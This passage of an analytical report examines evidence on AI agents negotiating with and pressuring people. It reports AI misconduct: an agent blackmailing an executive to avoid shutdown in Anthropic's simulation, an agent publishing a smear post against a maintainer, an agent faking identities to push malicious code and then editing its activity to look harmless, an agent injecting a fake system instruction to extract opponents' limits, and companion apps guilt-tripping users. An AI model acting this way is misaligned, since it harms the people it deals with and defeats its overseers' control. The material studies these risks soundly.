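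| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller the buyer's preferences helped the buyer. The seller's own score fell by 0.044, a borderline significant drop. The standard errors suggest that the true change was between about −0.10 and +0.01, so the information helped the seller very little, if at all.

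The scores seem to cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as 0, the informed seller averaged 0.31, compared with 0.39 when neither side had a list. The buyer's gain also disappears (0.56 compared with 0.57).

The sellers' reasoning did draw on the list. Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it replies, and Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to pick out every statement about what the other side wanted. A statement was correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and got the direction right. Informed agents scored well above uninformed ones, and informed buyers passed 70% by the middle of the negotiation. Informed agents could score well just by repeating the list in their instructions, but the results do mean that the sellers had the right information available when they decided what to offer.

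### Where the advantage went

To find out what the agents did with their knowledge, the researchers measured two things each time an agent changed its offer. The concession measures how far the offer moved in the direction the agent thought the other side wanted:

concession = sum of max(0, d × Δ).

Here Δ is the change in a term as a fraction of its range, and d is +1 if the other side seems to want more of that term and −1 if it seems to want less. The own gain is the average change in the terms the agent prioritises most, with changes in the agent's favour counted as positive.

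Suppose a seller's two priorities are a high price and a late delivery date, and it cuts the price by 10% of the range because the buyer wants a lower price. The concession is (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.1. If the seller also makes delivery later by 30% of its range, the seller's own gain is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.1, so the trade is sensible. If it asks for nothing in return, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0)/2 = −0.05.

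The agents mostly did the second of these. When they made a concession, their own gain was typically around zero or negative, and the agent with the extra information tended to get the least in return. Sellers with a list of what the buyer wanted used it to choose what to give away.

The sellers made most of their concessions on terms other than price. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior didn't get a higher price in return, with an average difference of under $1,000. The final price depended heavily on the first price either side mentioned and only weakly on how much price mattered to each side. A person bargaining with such an agent might therefore gain more from naming a price first than from studying its priorities.

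To test whether the agents only needed a reminder to ask for something back, the researchers made both agents fill in a plan before each offer that named one thing to give and one thing to demand. For informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to the best available ones. In one exchange, the buyer offered to change the down payment if the seller allowed $7,000 for the old car. The seller replied by offering free accessories if the trade-in value went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense by itself, but the seller's undid the trade-in increase that the buyer had asked for.

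Some of this softness may come from the prompt. Every agent was told that making a deal was important, that any deal above its walk-away point was better than none, and that it shouldn't let the perfect be the enemy of the good. This advice is reasonable, but it encourages concessions. It doesn't explain why sellers conceded more than buyers, since both got the same advice.

### Whether stronger models do better

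Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with one other model, DeepSeek-R1. Informing the seller again raised the buyer's score, by 0.070, while the seller's fell by 0.016. This time negotiations did not fail more often, and buyers were more accommodating than Qwen3's. Both models date from 2025, and nobody has reported the same test with the leading models of 2026.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, claim that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models, but they tested only four small ones from OpenAI. Each model bargained with a copy of itself over a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller. Human pairs in an earlier study typically settled at $230,000, but two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole $10,000 gain. Some sellers revealed their minimum early, although their instructions forbade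 it. The models also mostly failed to adjust when the researchers gave one side a better alternative or a tighter deadline. This is good evidence that small models misjudge their bargaining position, but it doesn't show much about the most capable ones.

The results from *PieArena* point the other way. GPT-5 ranked first when models negotiated with each other. Prompting models to track the other side's wishes and plan ahead significantly improved the joint results of several weaker models, but GPT-5 did about equally well without these prompts. Stronger models may already do both unprompted. But Zhu and colleagues didn't vary how much a model knew about its opponent, so they can't say whether GPT-5 would have benefited from a list like the one that didn't help Qwen3.

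Some evidence suggests that a capable model can use such knowledge in a simpler task. In the game with three proposals, o3 did far better against the rational bot once it could see the bot's values, but it only had to choose two facts to reveal. In a car deal with ten terms, an agent has to give something up now for a return that it may have to defend several messages later, against an opponent with its own plans. The two models in the car study do seem to have had trouble profiting from what they knew, though newer models may well have less trouble.

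### What ruthlessness costs

Knowing the other side's limit did help one agent in a competition run by MIT researchers, though it got that knowledge by tricking its opponents. Entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then played each other in over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The agent, called Inject+Voss, sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening one to their best and final one. The message promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answer, and many opponents evidently complied.

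Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) found that Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other agent. Their paper, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, is an earlier account of the competition and covers about 120,000 negotiations. Whenever an opponent offered worse terms than the reservation price it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to do that. A reservation price is far easier to use than a ranked list of ten terms because it is a single number. The trick wouldn't work on Ruth, but it might work on an AI assistant that she had asked to bargain for her.

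Another entrant told its agent, called "The Art of the Deal", to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it reached so few deals that it struggled to claim value for itself.

As in the ultimatum game, claiming a larger share raises an agent's average gain only if enough negotiations still end in a deal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a friendly agent takes 48% of the surplus in each deal and reaches a deal 85% of the time, so it averages about 41%. A ruthless agent that takes 65% must reach a deal at least 63% of the time to match that. If half its opponents walk away because of its manner, it averages under 33%.

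Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each AI agent's instructions for warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less out of them, while dominant agents got more out of theirs. MIT Sloan's headline finding that warm agents did better therefore depends on how many negotiations end in an impasse, and may not hold where the other side can't easily leave.

An agent can also combine the two. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, then use everything it learned from listening to claim as much value as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value, and its opponents were satisfied. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared a written analysis before each negotiation, including the point at which it would walk away. It reached a deal 81% of the time and still claimed more value than 93% of the other agents.

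All the agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' account ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Their prompts told them they could walk away, and they faced no social consequences for doing so. People may find it harder to leave, or they may take more offence. In the part of the competition with human opponents, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, but the researchers were still collecting data and had too few negotiations per agent to rank the agents reliably. People's satisfaction ratings did correlate with those of AI agents (r = 0.54), which gives some reason to expect people to dislike the same opponents. It is still unknown how often people would walk out on "The Art of the Deal".

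## What happens outside the laboratory

People outside an experiment can refuse an AI, ask someone else for advice or report the AI, and they may lose something real by giving in. But the evidence from these settings is much weaker, because hardly anyone records every attempt or has a control group.

### Two software maintainers

Open-source projects rely on maintainers, often volunteers, to decide which proposed changes to accept. This puts them in much the same position as Ruth, whose approval is also required. In 2026, AI agents pressured at least two maintainers.

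Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code. Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a human who understands any new code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), on The Shamblog, he writes that the agent then researched him online and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, based partly on invented details.

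Shambaugh sees the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, and it failed. It did better with onlookers, but the evidence is one person's impression. In a follow-up, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he happened to see sided with the agent, usually in places that linked to the agent's post rather than to his account or the original discussion.

Going public brought Shambaugh support, but the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations he had never written, apparently invented by an AI tool. It later retracted the article. The agent's operator eventually contacted him anonymously. According to The Shamblog, the operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, though nobody can check this denial. The operator left the agent running for six days after the post and did not explain why.

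The agent punished Shambaugh without threatening him first, which is a poor way to get compliance because accepting the code could no longer prevent the post once it was online. Exposure also did the operator little harm, since nobody knew who they were.

The second case came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

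In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure environment, where it could do no damage. When someone publicly challenged Mythos 5, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name.

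Being caught in public changed the agent's tactics but didn't stop it. AISI noticed unusual network traffic through its own monitoring, rather than hearing from anyone the agent had approached, and stopped the agent within about an hour.

AISI found no real-world harm from the incident, but it says several attempts came close to succeeding, because stopping them depended on people being alert. The institute also urges caution in interpreting the incident, because it had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, and a mistake in the instructions made some tasks look impossible by legitimate means. The technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog, does not settle how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

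Neither maintainer had to win an argument with the agent. Shambaugh applied a rule about who may contribute, and the other maintainer declined to approve code that looked wrong. As far as they knew at the time, refusing would do them little harm. Ruth has a similar rule, but the agent asking for her signature can claim to speak for her employer.

### Four months on Reddit

Unlike Shambaugh, the members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, did not know that they were dealing with an AI. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta".

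From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where users award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The team's unreviewed draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports how often the AI-written comments earned one.

| Who wrote the comment | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
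| AI that had personal details about the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI that had only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users | 3% | 2–3% |

Another model had guessed the personal details from people's posting history. Using them added about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. This is consistent with the small benefit of personalisation in the British experiments.

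The gap between AI and ordinary users is large, but the 3% includes every hasty reply. The draft also compares the AI with individual users. The version with personal details did better than about 98% of the forum's experts, who had already earned at least 30 deltas. By that measure, it was as good as a very good human persuader, though a few people were better.

The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it excluded all posts that were later deleted. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, and they were spread evenly over the three groups, the best rate would fall from 18% to about 8%. The true rate could be anywhere between those figures, or higher. The human baseline might change as well, so this doesn't show that the exclusions created the AI's lead.

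These people had asked others to change their minds and would have lost nothing by awarding a delta, but 82% of them gave none to the most successful version of the AI.

The comments also relied on deception, which is manipulation by the definitions used here. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, an abuse counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The published figures don't show how much the false identities contributed, because the team didn't compare comments with and without them.

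The draft reports that no user ever voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments. But Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts. This didn't tell people who had already read the comments that an AI had written them. Pursuit asks in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* why Reddit banned the accounts only after the moderators complained.

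The experiment became public because the researchers disclosed it themselves. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that they notified the moderators, who then told the users. The consequences came quickly:

- Reddit banned all the accounts and announced "formal legal demands" against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.
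- The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, the moderators said, and its ethics committee promised stricter reviews.
- The researchers decided not to publish their results. They first defended the study as important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, then apologised.

Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that responsibility remained in dispute. The university said the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its staff or students took part.

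Exposure therefore had serious consequences for people with careers and a university to answer to. An anonymous operator with throwaway accounts would have faced little more than the bans. The penalties came after four months of successful persuasion, so they could only discourage future attempts. They also couldn't undo the damage to the forum, whose purpose depends on members trusting that they are arguing with people.

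### Threats in a simulated office

The best-known evidence about AI blackmail comes from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several companies into a fictional firm, where each could read and send email. In the main blackmail scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic designed the scenario so that threatening the executive was one of the few ways the model could avoid the shutdown.

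Many of the models made the threat. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

The 96% measures how often the model attempted blackmail (what Google DeepMind calls propensity), not whether the blackmail would work (efficacy). The executive was fictional, and a run counted as blackmail once the model sent its threat, regardless of how he might have responded.

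The figures may not even measure propensity accurately. In a further test, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation. The model blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test. Tests might therefore understate the danger, but the model classified the runs itself, and those it judged real may have differed in other ways.

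Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 had never resorted to blackmail in this test. That is the company's own result, on a scenario it had published and had strong reason to train against. AISI's incident involved an Anthropic model newer than Haiku 4.5, which deceived real people without being told to. That model had a different task, and AISI mentions no blackmail threat. The two results are compatible, because a model that stops making one kind of threat can still pressure people in other ways.

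### Suppliers and shopkeepers

Most bargaining between people and AI is much more routine than this. MIT Sloan says Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, but gives no results.

*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot of a negotiating chatbot from a company called Pactum. Two of the article's four authors worked for Walmart and so had an interest in the results. The article reports that the chatbot reached a deal with 64% of 89 suppliers, against a target of 20%, and saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated. It also got Walmart more time to pay.

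If the figures are right, about 32 of the 89 suppliers made no deal, even though they were negotiating with one of the largest customers in the world. The 57 who agreed presumably found the terms acceptable, since the chatbot could offer them something in return. A saving of 1.5% doesn't suggest that it pushed suppliers to their limits. The pilot also had no comparison group of suppliers who negotiated with a human buyer, and it used an older kind of software that followed a structured script. It therefore shows that companies will make deals with a machine, but gives little idea of what concessions a current language model could get from them.

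When Anthropic tried an AI as a shopkeeper, the people did most of the persuading. In *Project Vend* (2025), the company and its partner Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Claude set the prices, ordered stock and talked to customers. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave some items away free. After one employee questioned having a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claude announced a plan to end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

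Anthropic reported that newer models and stricter procedures improved the business in a second phase. But when the *Wall Street Journal* put a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock. The reporters were playing, and knew that nobody would blame them for taking a free snack. Still, an agent that concedes so easily is unlikely to wear down a determined human opponent. People who bargain with such a system may gain more by making demands than by guarding against its arguments.

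Anthropic also ran a marketplace, *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude negotiated on both sides. Sixty-nine employees told their agents what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents made 186 deals. People whose agent ran on a stronger model got better terms on average, but those with a weaker model didn't seem to notice they had done worse. They had no reason to resist or complain, because they never saw the deal a better negotiator would have got. In the laboratory bargaining games, by contrast, everyone could see how the money was divided.

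### When the app doesn't want you to leave

Companion apps, which simulate a friend or romantic partner, offer a more direct test of resistance. Saying goodbye is a simple decision, but many of these apps make more money the longer people stay, so the companies behind them have a reason to discourage it.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. In more than a third of them, the app replied with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as if it were physically holding them back. One of the six, a wellness app, did none of this, so the behaviour isn't inevitable.

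The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After a manipulative reply, people sent up to 14 times as many messages as after a neutral one. People normally write almost nothing after saying goodbye, so even a 14-fold increase can mean only a short delay. They stayed out of curiosity, or because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves.

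This makes reactance more complicated than it seemed in the persuasion experiments. Pressure made people angry, and the anger kept them talking, which is what the company wanted. But the pressure may have hurt the company more than it helped in the long run, because people who received the manipulative replies were more likely to say that they would stop using the app and speak badly of it to others. Needy and coercive messages caused the strongest reaction, and hints that the user was missing something caused a weaker one.

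The evidence of a backlash is what people said they would do, and none of them had spent months getting attached to the companion. A real user might feel manipulated and come back the next evening anyway. The companies could check their records to see whether people who had received such replies cancelled more often.

### What it costs to reach someone

Most persuaders, unlike an app that people already open every day, have to find their audience. Political campaigns spend heavily just to get a hearing. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

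In two survey experiments with over 10,000 people, Chen and colleagues compared conversations with Claude to videos of human advocates and real campaign advertisements. The two approaches were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, both raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks. The researchers then estimated what it would cost to get people to watch an ad or talk to a chatbot in ordinary life, basing the chatbot estimate on real advertising campaigns on Meta's platforms.

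The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the share of people reached who change their minds:

| Method | Cost per person | Assumed effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Meta ad inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta ad that also offers $1 for chatting | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
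| Paid survey volunteers who chat | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

This is the source of the often-repeated claim that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. (The published version gives a range of $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*.)

The effect column explains most of the result. Chen and colleagues assumed that an ad in real life has only 1% of the effect it has in a survey, where people must watch it and pay attention, but that a chatbot keeps 100% of its effect. They call the ad figure conservative. It is the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, whose median estimate was 14%.

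With the same prices, we can calculate the cost of an ad for any other assumption. If d is the share of the ad's survey effect that survives in real life, then

cost per persuaded voter = $0.05 / (0.05 × d) = $1/d.

At d = 1% this gives $100, but at the median expert's 14% it is only about $7, roughly a tenth of the chatbot's cost with unpaid Meta ads. The chatbot is cheaper only if less than about 1.4% to 2.1% of the ad's effect survives, depending on how the campaign finds people to chat. Any loss in the chatbot's effect would raise its cost further. Some loss is likely, because Chen and colleagues found that people who came from Meta seemed less willing to engage than the survey volunteers. The estimate therefore doesn't establish that persuasion by AI is cheaper.

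Newer models could make the comparison more favorable to chatbots. Simon notes that in the experiments around three elections, conversations with AI moved people's preferences more than video ads did. If a chatbot were twice as persuasive as Chen and colleagues assumed, the $74 would fall to $37, but the chatbot still wouldn't influence people who never start a conversation with it.

Nearly everyone is in that group. The Meta ad that offered $1 reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, which is 0.9%. If each of those conversations had the full effect of 5 percentage points, the average effect on everyone who saw the ad would be

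0.009 × 5 ≈ 0.044 points.

That is about the same as the 0.05 points assumed for someone who sees the YouTube ad. A conversation loses its advantage over a discounted video once we count the people who scroll past.

Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the Meta ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. Inviting every active American user of the survey platform, about 110,000 people, would yield only 5,500. Effects of this size could decide a close election, but they don't show that AI persuasion is irresistible.

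Because of this difficulty, Simon argues that attention is the bottleneck. The donation experiment supports him in one respect, because AI's lead over the canvassers began only after people had agreed to have the conversation for pay. Simon also reports that conversations in the large British study were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. A campaign that could get twice as many people to read a leaflet as to chat would therefore do better with the leaflet.

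His argument is strongest for a persuader that has to approach strangers, and much weaker for one that people already consult. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If a company, or someone who had tampered with its system, wanted to influence those users, it could skip the expensive step of approaching them. The same is true of a companion app, or a purchasing agent whose messages Ruth has to read. No field study has measured how much an assistant could influence its regular users this way, and running one without consent would repeat the mistake made on Reddit.

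### Why refusals are easier to find

Both maintainers refused, but this is weak evidence that people outside the laboratory usually do, since we know about these cases partly because somebody refused. A person who complies may never find out that anything was wrong, or may be too embarrassed to mention it.

To see how much this can distort the picture, let p be the share of people who comply, a the chance that someone who refuses reports the approach, and b the chance that someone who complies does. Then

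share of reports that describe a refusal = (1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + pb].

Suppose 90% of people approached comply, and 20% of those who refuse report the approach, but only 1% of those who comply do. Out of 1,000 approaches, 20 reports would come from the 100 people who refused and 9 from the 900 who complied. Refusals would make up 69% of the reported cases, although only 10% of people refused. If nobody who complied reported it, every reported case would be a refusal, whatever the real refusal rate.

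The Reddit experiment is a rare case where people were persuaded by AI without knowing it and this later became public. If its three groups were about the same size, the AI comments earned roughly 70 deltas. The people who awarded them didn't report the accounts as AI because they didn't know. If the researchers had not disclosed the experiment, the public record of those four months might contain no successful AI persuasion.

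Incident databases don't solve this. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* documents the attack on Shambaugh using six reports, four of them his own blog posts. The database accepts close variants of a known incident without outside coverage, which implies that a new kind of incident needs coverage. So before a new kind of incident is recorded, someone has to notice it, be willing to talk about it and find an audience. Shambaugh could do all three because he already had a blog and understood how such agents work.

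Fraud reports may have the opposite bias and include too many people who complied, because someone who loses a lot of money has a strong reason to go to the police, while someone who deletes a suspicious message has hardly any reason to tell anyone. Both kinds of record probably omit small, undramatic compliance, such as an accountant releasing one payment early to a genuine supplier.

Two refusals would be weak evidence even without these biases. If each maintainer had independently had a 78% chance of giving in, both would still have refused about 5% of the time, so a success rate that high can only just be ruled out at the usual 5% threshold.

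A better count has to include every time an AI approached someone, not just the reported cases. AISI could review all 122 runs because it kept complete logs, and Walmart knew how many suppliers its chatbot had contacted. But AISI's logs cover only a handful of people whom an agent tried to deceive, and Walmart's suppliers were free to bargain and faced no reported deception. Companies that run chatbots and companion apps hold far larger records, but outsiders can't inspect most of them.
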